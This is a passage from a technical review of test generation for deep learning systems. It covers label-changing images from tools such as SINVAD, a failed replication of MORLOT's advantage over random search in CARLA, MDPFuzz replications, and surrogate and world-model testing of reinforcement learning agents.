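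SINVAD encodes an image as a latent vector, searches for changes to that vector and decodes the changed vectors into test images. In the version that Riccio and Tonella later evaluated, each mutation adds a random number to one element of the vector. The classifier's confidence values can guide the search towards misclassification.

Random search could use the same decoder by drawing latent vectors from the bell-shaped distribution, but a person would have to label each resulting image. Randomly changing the latent vector of a labelled image avoids this work only if the changes preserve the label.

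Kang and colleagues collected 18,000 ratings from more than 500 people on 800 images designed to confuse a network. Raters found SINVAD's images more confusing than those made by other methods, because SINVAD's resembled two classes at once. Kang and colleagues treat this as evidence that the search stays among realistic images. The result also calls for caution, because an image that looks equally like a 4 and a 9 has no single correct label, so the network can't be said to misclassify it.

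SINVAD also searches for pairs of classes that a network confuses. In an experiment with deliberately mixed-up training labels, it revealed the problem sooner than the standard test images did. Those images are an unguided baseline, but they are existing images, not random draws from the decoder.

### Images that change their true label

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured how many reported failures were real. They count an image as *valid* if a person can confidently give it a label from the classifier's domain. A valid image is *label-preserving* if it still shows what the original showed. If a 5 is changed into a clear 1, the new image is valid but not label-preserving, and a network that labels it 1 is correct.

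The researchers collected misclassified images from five generators. They took 100 images per generator for handwritten digits, 100 for photographed house numbers and 20 for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. All the digits started as a 5, and all the ImageNet images as a pizza. Two people judged each image, and the researchers discarded it if the two disagreed about its validity.

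Multiplying the share of images that were valid by the share of valid images that kept their label gives roughly the share of reported failures that were real.

| Generator | What it changes | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 99% | 48% | 95% |
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 75% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepJanus | Curves | 93% | 5% | Not tested |
| SINVAD | Latent vector | 58% | 8% | 50% |
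| Feature Perturbations | Values inside a generative model | 53% | 37% | 100% |

The ImageNet figures are uncertain because there were so few images. For SINVAD, the two judges agreed on only ten.

Checking validity alone would rank the tools differently. People recognised all of SINVAD's handwritten digits as digits, compared with 81% of DeepXplore's, but SINVAD changed the true label so often that fewer of its failures were real. On house numbers, 90% of SINVAD's images were valid, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit, 5. If SINVAD and DLFuzz had each reported 100 house-number failures, about 8 of SINVAD's and 48 of DLFuzz's would have been real.

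DLFuzz stays close to the original image, which helps keep the label correct but limits what it can find, so its high scores do not mean that its tests are varied. DeepJanus did poorly on house numbers because it used the same curves as for handwriting. These curves turned colour photographs into black-and-white outlines, and people often could not recognise the original digit.

Software can filter out some invalid images. The study tested two filters that reject images an autoencoder can't reconstruct well. Overall, the filters accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with people 78% of the time. But they measure how closely an image resembles the training data, so they can't detect that a 5 has become a realistic 1. They also accepted every ImageNet image, including some from SINVAD that people found meaningless.

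The fitness function can make this problem worse. It rewards a drop in the network's confidence that the image is a 5, whether the network has made a mistake or the image has really turned into a 6. A guided search can therefore become very effective at changing which digit the image shows. Random changes can produce the same false failures, but random search does not generate more tests from them.

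Better classifiers also have a higher share of false failures. Suppose a generator changes the true label of a share *q* of its images, and the network is right about all of these but wrong about a share *e* of the others. The share of reported failures that are false is then:

*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*) · *e*)

If 2% of generated images no longer match their original labels and the network's error rate on the others is 10%, about 17% of reported failures are false. If the error rate drops to 1%, the false share rises to 67%. This fits the DeepJanus results, in which people failed to recognise more of the images generated for the better network. The classifiers in these studies were small or already old when tested, so testers of stronger classifiers have even more reason to check labels.

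More recent work takes label changes into account from the start. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024, published at the ICST testing conference in 2025) runs different generative models in the same test generator. It compares how many usable starting images each model produces, how many misclassifications the generator finds and how many iterations it needs. Several people judge each generated image. The benchmark is designed to compare generative models, not to test whether guided search beats random draws from the same model.

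*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) focuses on choosing which boundary to test. In conventional software, a tester can pick values near known limits, and five values for each of two parameters give only 25 combinations. An image classifier has no such list of limits, and DeepJanus and SINVAD do not target a particular neighbouring class. The paper proposes using the network's uncertainty to choose one. If the network ranks 6 second for an image of a 5, images of a 6 are more promising material for a boundary test than images from an unrelated class.

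A random choice among the nine digits other than 5 would pick 6 one time in nine, and with ImageNet's 1,000 classes the chance of picking a particular other class would be one in 999. Targeting could therefore save many tests even if the rest of the search were random. But people may find it hard to tell a 5 from a 6 near the boundary between them, so the tests most likely to cause a misclassification are also among those that most need a human check.

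## Collisions in CARLA: a reported win over random that did not replicate

Most generators of driving tests fix the whole test before the simulation begins. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) introduced MORLOT, which changes the traffic and weather while the car is driving. The paper, presented at a leading software engineering conference in 2023, reported that MORLOT beat random search by a wide margin. In 2024 another group reran the experiment and traced the margin to a setting in the code that hid most of the collisions random search had caused.

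### How MORLOT chooses an action

MORLOT uses reinforcement learning to train a program, the *agent*, that controls the car's surroundings and earns reward for bringing the car closer to a failure. The system under test was TransFuser, a neural network that plans a car's path from camera images and lidar data. At the time, TransFuser ranked highest among publicly available systems on the CARLA simulator's leaderboard.

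TransFuser had to meet nearly the same six requirements as Pylot in the team's SAMOTA study, covering lane keeping, collisions with vehicles, pedestrians and static objects, traffic lights and arrival in time. It drove three routes, a straight road, a left turn and a right turn. Each test began in sunny weather with another car 10 metres ahead and a pedestrian on the footpath 20 metres away. At every simulation step the agent chose one of 17 actions:

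- four change the throttle or steering of the car ahead;
- six change the rain, the fog or the position of the sun;
- six change the pedestrian's speed or direction;
- one does nothing.

Each action makes only a small change, such as a tenth of full throttle. A test can last up to 2,500 steps, so there are about 10<sup>3,076</sup> possible sequences of actions.

The agent learns by *Q-learning*, which keeps a table with a row for each state (a snapshot of the cars, the pedestrian and the weather) and a column for each action. The entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. After each action, the algorithm corrects the entry:

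new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* · (*r* + *γ* · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*))

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new state, and the maximum is over all actions *a*′ available there. MORLOT sets the learning rate *α* to 0.01 and the discount *γ*, which makes later rewards count for less, to 0.9. If an entry is 10, the reward is 5 and the best entry in the new state is 20, the entry rises to 10 + 0.01 × (5 + 0.9 × 20 − 10) = 10.13. Because the updates are this small, learning a reliable value takes many visits to the same state.

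The agent picks a random action with probability *ε* and otherwise picks the action with the highest entry. Over the first fifth of the budget, *ε* falls from 1 to 0.1.

MORLOT keeps a separate table and reward for each requirement. For collisions, the reward is 1 divided by the distance to the object, and the reward for any violation is 1,000,000. At each step, the agent compares the latest rewards for the requirements it has not yet violated and uses the table for the one closest to violation. If the other car is 10 metres away and the pedestrian is 20 metres away, the rewards are 0.1 and 0.05, so the agent uses the table for vehicle collisions. MORLOT then updates every table based on the result.

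### The original comparison

Ul Haq and colleagues ran MORLOT, random search and the evolutionary methods MOSA and FITEST ten times each on every route. Each run lasted four hours, enough for roughly 48 tests at about five minutes each. They scored a run by how many of the six requirements it violated at least once. Their counts give these averages:

| Requirements violated, out of six | Straight | Left turn | Right turn |
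|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| MOSA | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| FITEST | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| MORLOT | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Effect size, MORLOT against random | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

MORLOT's advantage over random search was significant on every route, with *p*-values of 0.001 or less. Ul Haq and colleagues attributed this to MORLOT using the result of each change to select the next, whereas the evolutionary methods, MOSA and FITEST, fix the whole sequence in advance and get a score only at the end. Neither evolutionary method did better than random search, and MOSA did significantly worse on the right turn.

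Much of the gap came from collisions with the other car. MORLOT caused such a collision in 22 of its 30 runs, while the other three methods caused none in their 90 runs combined. Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that only MORLOT could control the other car well enough.

The timing of MORLOT's lead is hard to reconcile with that explanation. MORLOT was already ahead at the first measurement, after 20 minutes, when it had chosen about four-fifths of its actions at random. It had barely started to use what it had learned, so it should have performed much like random search.

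### The same experiment with working collision detection

In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison between MORLOT and random search with the original code. They used the same version of TransFuser and the same three routes, and first checked that TransFuser drove the routes without violations when nothing interfered. They ran each method 20 times per route, again for four hours a run.

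They found an undocumented true-or-false flag in the code, named "RL", which determines how the program detects violations. CARLA's sensors record each collision in a file. When the flag is true, the program reads this file at every step and then deletes it, which is what MORLOT needs. Random search reads the file only at the end of a test, so it needs the flag to be false. Otherwise, the program detects random search's collisions only from the distances it calculates between objects.

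Those distances are a poor way to detect a collision. The program measures the distance between the centres of the boxes that enclose two objects and records a collision only when it reaches zero. When one four-metre car runs into the back of another, their centres are still four metres apart. MORLOT's code avoids this problem by setting the distance to the collision threshold whenever a sensor reports a collision.

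The flag was true by default, so Giamattei and colleagues ran random search with it set to true and with it set to false, and compared the average number of violations per run.

| Violations per run | Straight | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLOT | 6.15 | 16.35 | 5.45 |
| Random search, with sensors | 6.20 | 15.35 | 5.30 |
| Random search, distances only | 1.70 | 5.50 | 1.10 |

With the sensors, random search caused about as many violations as MORLOT. Without them, MORLOT appeared three to five times as good, although both versions of random search chose actions the same way.

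Giamattei and colleagues tested for significance using the number of requirements violated, as in the original study. The Friedman test, which checks whether any of several methods differs from the others, found a difference on every route. In pairwise comparisons, MORLOT and random search with sensors did not differ significantly (*p* = 1.00, 0.86 and 1.00), while both beat random search without sensors (*p* < 0.0001 each time). MORLOT was no faster either. Twenty runs could miss a small difference, but would be unlikely to miss one as large as the original effect sizes.

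The results for each requirement make it very likely that the original study mistakenly ran random search without sensors. On the left turn, random search with sensors caused an average of 9.2 collisions with the other car per run, so ten runs without any would be practically impossible. Random search without sensors caused none on any route, as in the original. The number of lane departures, which the program can detect from distances, was nearly the same with and without sensors.

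MOSA and FITEST also had no vehicle collisions in the original study, so they probably had the same problem. Giamattei and colleagues didn't rerun them, and how they compare with MORLOT is still unknown. The MORLOT team later added the flag to the code's instructions.

In effect, the original study gave MORLOT and random search different test oracles, and no statistical test can correct for that. One safeguard is to record the tests from each generator and pass them all through the same detection code. An even simpler check for MORLOT is to keep *ε* at 1 for the whole run, so that the program chooses every action at random but detects failures exactly as in a normal MORLOT run.

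### Why the tables learned so little

The corrected comparison does not explain why an agent with four hours of feedback did no better than chance. Giamattei and colleagues found that MORLOT almost never saw the same state twice. Ul Haq and colleagues describe dividing the road into a grid and rounding speeds to one decimal place, but according to the replication, the code joined the unrounded values of 19 variables into a string. Speeds of 5.01 and 5.02 metres per second therefore produced different states. The table grew by nearly one row per step, and a new row contains no experience to guide the choice of action.

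The rounding described in the original paper might not have been enough either. With the stated rounding increments, the rain, fog and light settings alone have over 100,000 combinations, and the state also includes the positions and speeds of both cars and the pedestrian. A four-hour run has at most about 120,000 steps.

The rewards had problems too. The reward for running a red light is zero until the car runs one, so it can't guide the agent toward doing so. The reward for not reaching the destination is highest at the start and falls as the car advances, almost regardless of what the agent does, so the agent can't learn from it which actions helped.

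The rule for choosing between tables made matters worse by comparing rewards as if they were on the same scale. Their averages ranged from 0.8 for the destination to 12.1 for vehicle collisions. Static objects averaged 6.8, because the car regularly passes near them, and lane departures averaged 1.7. Once MORLOT had violated the easier requirements, it therefore kept searching for a collision with a static object, which no method found in either study. Ul Haq and colleagues had designed MORLOT partly to avoid wasting time on requirements that cannot be violated.

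### A neural network instead of a table

Giamattei and colleagues then tested whether a better agent could beat random search. They gave it one requirement at a time, so that rewards for different requirements did not conflict, and replaced the table with a *deep Q-network* (DQN), a neural network that takes the 19 state variables and estimates the value of each of the 17 actions. Similar states give similar estimates, so the agent can apply what it learns in one state to others like it.

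The network was small, with three hidden layers of 38, 38 and 19 units. It learned from random batches of 32 experiences, drawn from a store of up to 2,000. For each experience, training moves the network's estimate towards

*r* + *γ* · max *Q*<sub>target</sub>(*s*′, *a*′)

where *Q*<sub>target</sub> is a copy of the network that the program updates only every 100 training steps. Without this copy, every correction would also shift the value that the network is trying to match.

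The rewards and actions stayed the same, and each method again had 20 four-hour runs per route. The main experiment counted collisions with the other car and included a Q-learning agent with a single table. That agent chose all 17 actions about equally often and did no better than random search on any route, so removing the competing requirements was not enough to give Q-learning an advantage.

The DQN caused about twice as many collisions as random search on the straight road and the right turn, and both differences were significant (*p* = 0.004 and 0.003). It also caused its first collision about an hour sooner on the straight road. It caused significantly fewer collisions than random search on the left turn (*p* = 0.002).

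Random search averaged about 11 collisions per run on the left turn, compared with one or fewer on the other routes, because of an obstacle at the start of the bend. Only two of the 17 actions steer the other car, one to each side, so random steering mostly cancels out. After 100 random steps, the steering has typically moved by about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, whereas an agent that always steered the same way would reach the limit. The randomly controlled car therefore drives nearly straight ahead, hits the obstacle, and stops partly in TransFuser's lane, where TransFuser runs into it.

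The DQN was at a disadvantage because its reward favoured getting close, so it learned to steer the other car to shorten the distance to TransFuser. On the straight road and the right turn, this helped the search because it also pushed the other car into roadside obstacles and left its rear in TransFuser's lane. On the left turn, it misled the search by bringing the cars closer together without making them collide.

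Giamattei and colleagues also tested two other requirements, comparing only the DQN with random search.

| DQN against random search | Straight | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the other car | Better | Worse | Better |
| Leaving the lane | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Collisions with the pedestrian | Worse | No significant difference | Worse |

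Across the nine comparisons with random search, the DQN was significantly better in two and significantly worse in three. The abstract of the paper by Giamattei and colleagues states that the DQN outperforms random search, but this is true only of vehicle collisions on two of the three routes, not of the results as a whole. The first version of the paper included only the results for vehicle collisions, where the DQN did best.

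The researchers note that the DQN tended to do better where random search rarely succeeded. Apart from the two clear wins, the evidence for this is weak. On the straight road, the DQN made the car leave its lane in 3 of 20 runs and random search in 1. On the right turn, the counts were 2 and 0. For pedestrians on the left turn, the DQN's lead narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.0505), and the researchers estimate that about 140 runs would be needed to settle whether it is real.

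Even the clear wins are in the number of failures, not their variety. Vehicle collisions on all three routes happened in much the same way, with the other car stopped partly in TransFuser's lane, usually after hitting an obstacle. An engineer would learn from the first such collision that TransFuser can't avoid a stationary car partly blocking its lane. The study didn't measure whether the DQN's additional collisions revealed anything else.

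### Other agents and what their training costs

Giamattei and colleagues recommend describing the state by the cars' relative positions, letting each action last several simulation steps, and offering manoeuvres such as a lane change instead of small steering corrections. *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (first released in 2025) uses a similar design. Its agents control two cars near Interfuser, another driving system in CARLA, and choose among six manoeuvres for each car. A test has only five decisions, so there are 12<sup>5</sup>, or about 250,000, possible sequences.

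That study compared its agents with random search only in a pilot experiment. It reports that the agents were significantly better and leaves random search out of the main experiments. The agents also trained on 1,200 tests before the 100 tests whose failures were counted. In the same simulation time, random search could run 1,300 tests. If only the failures in the final 100 count, a trained agent has to cause failures 13 times as often per test to match the total from random search, which is impossible if more than 7.7% of random tests fail. The agent needs a smaller advantage if the tester also keeps the failures found during training or can reuse the trained agent.

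The same question applies to *DeepQTest* (Lu, Yue and colleagues, 2023), which trained DQN agents to test the Apollo driving system in the SVL simulator. It compared three rewards, based on time to collision, distance to obstacles and sudden changes in acceleration, and used weather records from San Francisco to keep conditions realistic. Over 20 repetitions on four roads, the agents caused more collisions than random search, and caused them sooner. The reward based on time to collision worked best. On average, DeepQTest produced a realistic collision within 10.57 seconds, but this figure is for agents that had already been trained.

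The DeepQTest result would be difficult to check the way Giamattei and colleagues checked MORLOT. They report that nobody has maintained the SVL simulator since 2022 and that its cloud servers have shut down.

Rare failures make training harder, because an agent that never causes a violation has little to learn from. *MARL-OT (2025)* therefore first trains several cooperating agents in simplified scenarios. Fixed rules then turn their decisions into realistic driving manoeuvres for the full test.

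Another way to avoid long sequences of actions is to learn only where the traffic should start. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes (2026)* uses reinforcement learning to train a generator of starting scenes, and ordinary driving programs then control all the vehicles. The paper ran every method's scenes with the same 12 combinations of these programs, so the differences between methods come from the starting scenes.

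| Source of the starting scenes | Less than 3 seconds from a collision | Collision caused by the car under test |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided samples from the base generator | 1.35% | 0.14% |
| Conditioned samples from the base generator | 3.62% | 0.38% |
| Generator trained by reinforcement learning | 5.64% | 0.97% |

At these rates, unguided sampling needs about 714 scenes for each collision that is the tested car's fault, and the trained generator needs about 103, a saving of about 611 simulations per collision. If training took 10,000 simulations, the trained generator would have to find 17 collisions to save more simulations than its training used. Conditioned sampling, which steers the base generator without reinforcement learning, needs about 263 scenes per collision. Compared with conditioned sampling, the trained generator saves only about 160 simulations per collision and would have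 to find 63 collisions to make up for its training.

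## Agents trained by reinforcement learning: rare failures and learned simulators

MORLOT intervenes at every step of a test. A simpler kind of test sets only the starting configuration, such as a car's position and the free parking spaces, and then lets the system act on its own. In this section, the system under test is itself an agent trained by reinforcement learning, and each attempt at its task is called an *episode*.

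*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) changes only the start of a scene, because altering it halfway through can produce a sequence of events that could not happen. Its oracle looks for crashes rather than odd actions, because a single bad action rarely matters. In one test, Pang, Yuan and Wang forced a driving agent to steer fully left or right in randomly chosen frames of a ten-second drive. None of 1,000 drives ended in a collision when 1% of the frames were altered, and only 11.5% did when half were.

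### How MDPFuzz chooses starting states

*Fuzzing* means running a program on large numbers of random or mutated inputs. MDPFuzz starts with a pool of random starting states and measures the *sensitivity* of each one. It shifts the state slightly, runs the agent from both the original and the shifted state, and divides the difference in total reward by the size of the shift. If a shift of 0.1 lowers the reward from 80 to 50, the sensitivity is 300. A state's chance of becoming the next parent is proportional to its sensitivity.

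MDPFuzz then mutates the parent and runs the result. It records a crash as a failure. A mutated state that does not crash joins the pool if it earned less reward than its parent or led to an unfamiliar sequence of states. To judge familiarity, MDPFuzz estimates the probability density of the sequence *s*<sub>0</sub>, *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>*M*−1</sub>:

*p*(*s*<sub>0</sub>) · Π<sub>*t*</sub> *p*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) / *p*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>)

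The formula assumes that each state depends only on the one before, which is the defining property of a *Markov decision process*, the MDP in the tool's name. Two mixtures of bell-shaped distributions supply the densities, one for single states and one for consecutive pairs. A sequence with a density below 0.01 counts as unfamiliar. In one example, after a sequence with a density of 0.008 enters the pool, the updated model gives similar sequences a density of about 0.048, so they no longer count as unfamiliar. The calculation takes a quarter of a second however many sequences the fuzzer has already processed, whereas comparing a new sequence with 1,000 stored ones took 54 seconds.

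In 12 hours, MDPFuzz found more than 80 crashes for each of five agents. Pang and colleagues also reported that it found more crashes than the same fuzzer did without the density estimate, but they did not compare it with random testing.

### The same fuzzer without the density estimate

Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, first ran the original code and found serious errors. In a task where several agents must reach landmarks without colliding, the code stored references to the starting states instead of copies. The states changed as each test ran, so the pool filled with final states. The code included an unguided fuzzer for only one task, and that fuzzer still calculated the densities without using them. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect but could not confirm that the original comparison used such a version, in which case the unguided fuzzer would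 have spent much of its 12 hours on a calculation it did not need.

After the errors were corrected, the unguided fuzzer found more failures than MDPFuzz in every task except CARLA, or three of the four. In those three, it ran as many tests in under six hours as MDPFuzz ran in twelve.

Mazouni and Gotlieb then rewrote both fuzzers from the published description and gave each method 5,000 tests, so that speed no longer mattered. The density estimate still did not help across the seven tasks. The unguided fuzzer found 175% more failures than the guided one in an aircraft collision-avoidance system, 33% more in CARLA and about as many on the other tasks. Calculating densities also more than doubled the running time on every task except CARLA, where the simulation is slow. None of the settings they tried made the estimate worthwhile.

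They noticed that most densities were either close to zero or practically infinite, because each density is the product of many ratios. Over 300 steps, ratios of 0.9 give a product of about 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>, and ratios of 1.1 give about 3 × 10<sup>12</sup>. Small errors in the estimated ratios can therefore change whether a sequence counts as unfamiliar.

Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing in six of the seven tasks, so mutating sensitive, low-reward states is useful. In the seventh, Lunar Lander, all three methods did equally well. In this task an agent lands a spacecraft, and each test sets the two components of the initial force on it. The agent had the lowest failure rate of the seven, about 0.5%, which should have left the fuzzers the most room to improve on random testing. Mazouni and Gotlieb also ran four million evenly spaced tests and found the failures concentrated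 in certain areas, which should have given a guided search an advantage.

One possible reason is that the fuzzers never mutate a known failure, except for those in the initial random sample. In the valet parking study, NSGA-II collected hundreds of failures by mutating known ones. But the fuzzers followed the same rule in the six tasks where they beat random testing, so it can't be the whole explanation.

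Random testing may also have found more varied failures in CARLA and the landmark task. In two-dimensional plots, its failures were widely scattered, while the fuzzers' failures formed clusters. The plots compress 406 input variables for CARLA into two, so they are weak evidence.

### Six methods with twelve hours each

Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a study released in July 2026 by a different team from the one behind SINVAD, compared five fuzzers with random testing. They chose agents that rarely failed on random starts:

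- MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill (1.1% failures);
- BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot on rough ground (1.6%);
- Roach, a driving agent in CARLA (7.2%).

A crash counted only if a second, more reliable agent completed the task from the same start. This rule excluded most impossible tests. The table gives the average number of crashes over five 12-hour runs.

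| Method | How it chooses tests | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz, updated | Mutates sensitive states | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| Random testing | Draws independently | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| QDFuzz | Looks for failures with distinct behaviour | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | Generates unusual starts with a diffusion model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | Favours states that a predictor network gets wrong | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
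| SeqDivFuzz | Stops tests that resemble earlier ones | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

Random testing came second on the first two tasks and fourth on CARLA. Kang's team used an updated MDPFuzz because of the replication, and they credit its success to low overhead. That suggests the updated version omits the density estimate, although they still mention the estimate in their summary of the method.

Random testing succeeded largely because it was fast. On BipedalWalker, it took about 0.1 seconds per test and ran about 445,000 tests, while QDFuzz took 0.33 seconds per test and ran 132,000. QDFuzz's tests failed three times as often (5.6% against 1.8%), but it still found fewer crashes in total. If each simulation took ten seconds, QDFuzz's extra quarter of a second per test would hardly matter, and it would find about three times as many crashes as random testing, provided its failure rate stayed the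 same over far fewer tests.

CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discarded starting states so quickly that they ran out within four hours on MountainCar and eight hours on BipedalWalker. Their low counts are therefore partly due to unused time.

Kang and colleagues conclude that guidance matters more as tasks become more complex. Three tasks can't establish this, because CARLA also has much slower tests and a higher failure rate than the other two. Guided testing was also erratic on CARLA, where the standard deviation of MDPFuzz's crash count was 55% of its average, compared with 4.5% for random testing.

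The evaluation treats two crashes as different if either the starting state or the path differs, so small variations of one crash all count. To measure variety, it groups crashes by the agent's behaviour. Random testing averaged 15.8 groups on BipedalWalker and 6.2 on CARLA, compared with 13.0 and 2.0 for MDPFuzz. Over all tasks, random testing did significantly better than MDPFuzz on this measure. G-Model did best on CARLA, with 10.4 groups, even though it found fewer crashes than MDPFuzz. When the evaluation grouped the starting states instead, the methods did not differ significantly.

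The team also retrained the BipedalWalker agent on the crashes from each method. After retraining on QDFuzz's crashes, a new QDFuzz search found 41.5% fewer crashes. But the agent's failures on 1,000 random starts went from 16 to 19, which could be chance. A drop in the crashes a fuzzer finds after retraining is therefore not evidence that the agent fails less often in general.

### Predicting failures from the training log

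A developer who has trained an agent already has thousands of recorded episodes. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, use these episodes to train a surrogate that predicts from a starting configuration whether the agent will fail. Their tool, INDAGO, searches for configurations with a high predicted probability of failure and simulates only those. It found 50% more failures than an earlier sampling method. The earlier method also used a learned predictor to pick the most promising configurations from a large random pool, so it was not plain random testing.

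*The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) adds a second objective, the distance from tests already selected. Its tool, INDAGO-Nexus, uses NSGA-II or a related algorithm to find configurations that score well on both objectives, then simulates one of them. In 50 runs on an agent that parks a car, it found a median of 10 failures of 7 kinds, against 14.5 failures of 5 kinds for INDAGO. On a self-driving car in the DonkeyCar simulator, it found 5.5 kinds against 3. On a humanoid robot learning to stay upright, both tools found only one kind. As in the valet parking study, rewarding variety produced fewer but more varied failures. The experiments did not include random testing, so they do not show whether random configurations would have been more varied still.

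The paper also reports that INDAGO-Nexus found its first failure up to 67% sooner, but this figure is doubtful. INDAGO's reported median time on DonkeyCar was 3,252, with an interquartile range of only 0.35. Times to a first failure vary far more than that, so 3,252 may be the length of a whole search.

### Simulating a test inside a learned model

INDAGO's surrogate uses only the start and the outcome of each episode. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, released in October 2026, also use what happened in between. They train a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what follows from the current state and an action. Running it repeatedly simulates a whole episode without the simulator or the agent:

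1. The network converts the starting configuration into a memory vector and draws a random vector to go with it.
2. It predicts the agent's next action.
3. It updates the memory from that action, the configuration and the previous vectors, and draws a new random vector.
4. It estimates the probability that the episode ends at this step and, if so, the probability that it ends in failure. It then returns to step 2.

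The network learns from the logged episodes to predict the next observation, reward and action, as well as the episode's ending. When it scores a new configuration, it has no recorded observations to correct its predictions. Training therefore also penalises differences between the random vectors the network would draw with and without seeing the latest observation.

The failure score of one simulated episode is:

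*s* = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *S*<sub>*t*−1</sub> · *d*<sub>*t*</sub> · *y*<sub>*t*</sub>

Here *d*<sub>*t*</sub> is the probability that the episode ends at step *t* if it has lasted until then, *S*<sub>*t*−1</sub> is the probability that it lasts until then, and *y*<sub>*t*</sub> is the predicted probability of failure. Suppose an episode has three steps, with ending probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 and failure probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The weights are 0.2, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.4, so the score is 0.02 + 0.24 + 0.36 = 0.62. DreamTest averages the scores of several simulated episodes because different random vectors produce different outcomes.

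The scores only need to rank failing configurations near the top. Xu's team measured this by average precision, which equals the failure rate for a random ordering. On held-out episodes, DreamTest scored 0.156 for parking (against 0.074 for the best rival surrogate), 0.210 for the humanoid (against 0.178) and 0.393 for DonkeyCar (against 0.263). Without the simulated episodes, the DonkeyCar score fell to 0.177, but the humanoid score barely changed. The humanoid's starting pose probably decides most of the outcome, whereas a car's failure depends on how it handles a whole road.

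### Fifty simulations each

Xu's team combined the surrogates with three search methods. *Ranking* scores 3,000 sampled configurations and selects the best 50. A genetic algorithm and a hill climber, which improves one configuration in small steps, start from failures in the training log. The team then ran each method's 50 configurations in the real simulator.

Searches that start from recorded failures can return those same failures, so the study counts only *novel* ones. A failure is novel if its configuration differs from every failing configuration in the log after rounding each number to four decimal places. This excludes exact copies but not near-copies, since moving a car by a millimetre is enough to make a failure novel.

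The table gives the average number of novel failures over ten runs. The DreamTest results come from an *ensemble* of ten world models, and the search averages their scores.

| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest with ranking | 6.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| DreamTest with genetic algorithm | 10.1 | 21.4 | 3.8 |
| DreamTest with hill climbing | 14.5 | 19.9 | 4.7 |
| Best rival surrogate, any search | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
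| Random testing | 0.5 | At most 4 | Below 1 |

DreamTest's lead over the best competing method was statistically significant on parking and DonkeyCar but not on the humanoid. No search method was best in all three environments. On DonkeyCar, 33 of the genetic algorithm's roughly 37 failures were exact copies from the log, and the novel ones covered barely more than one kind of behaviour. Ranking, which is random search with a filter and no evolution, did best on DonkeyCar and matched the other methods on the humanoid. In those two environments, DreamTest's advantage over random testing came from the surrogate rather than the optimiser.

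Random testing's result on DonkeyCar is hard to explain. When Xu and colleagues reran logged configurations with the final agent, 12.8% failed, so 50 similar random tests should produce about 6.4 failures, but random testing averaged less than one. For parking and the humanoid, the same calculation gives 0.7 and 3.3, in line with the reported results. The random generator may have produced easier roads than those in the log, or the baseline may be faulty. At 6.4 failures, random testing would have roughly matched the best rival surrogate, and DreamTest would have found about twice as many failures as random testing instead of more than twelve times as many.

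### Counting the cost of training

The budget of 50 simulations leaves out the episodes that trained the surrogates. The logs contain 5,099 episodes for parking, 12,000 for the humanoid and 5,779 for DonkeyCar. Xu's team argues that training DreamTest needs no additional simulations, because the developer had to run these episodes anyway to train the agent. That argument is fair if the developer kept complete logs. By contrast, the 1,000 simulations behind the 2016 pedestrian-detection surrogates were run only for testing.

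An outside tester without the logs would have to run simulations to create comparable data. If those simulations count toward the testing budget, DreamTest no longer beats random testing. The next table gives the number of failures random tests should find if the final agent fails on them as often as it does on logged configurations.

| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the final agent | 1.4% | 6.6% | 12.8% |
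| DreamTest's best result | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Random testing, 50 tests | 0.7 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Random testing, 50 tests plus as many as in the log | 72 | 795 | 746 |

Even if only 1% of random DonkeyCar tests fail, 5,829 of them would produce about 58 failures. This objection does not affect DreamTest's lead over the other surrogates, because they were all trained on the same logs.

A developer who has the logs can also use them without a surrogate, by rerunning the configurations that failed during training. This scores zero in the study because none of the failures are novel. It is still useful, because the logged failures come from earlier versions of the agent and rerunning them shows whether the final version still fails. The number of outcomes that changed on rerunning implies that about 40% of the recorded failures in parking and the humanoid still failed, and about 60% in DonkeyCar.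 Rerunning 50 in each environment would confirm about 20, 20 and 30 failures, respectively. DreamTest is worth its complexity only if the developer needs failures that are not in the log.

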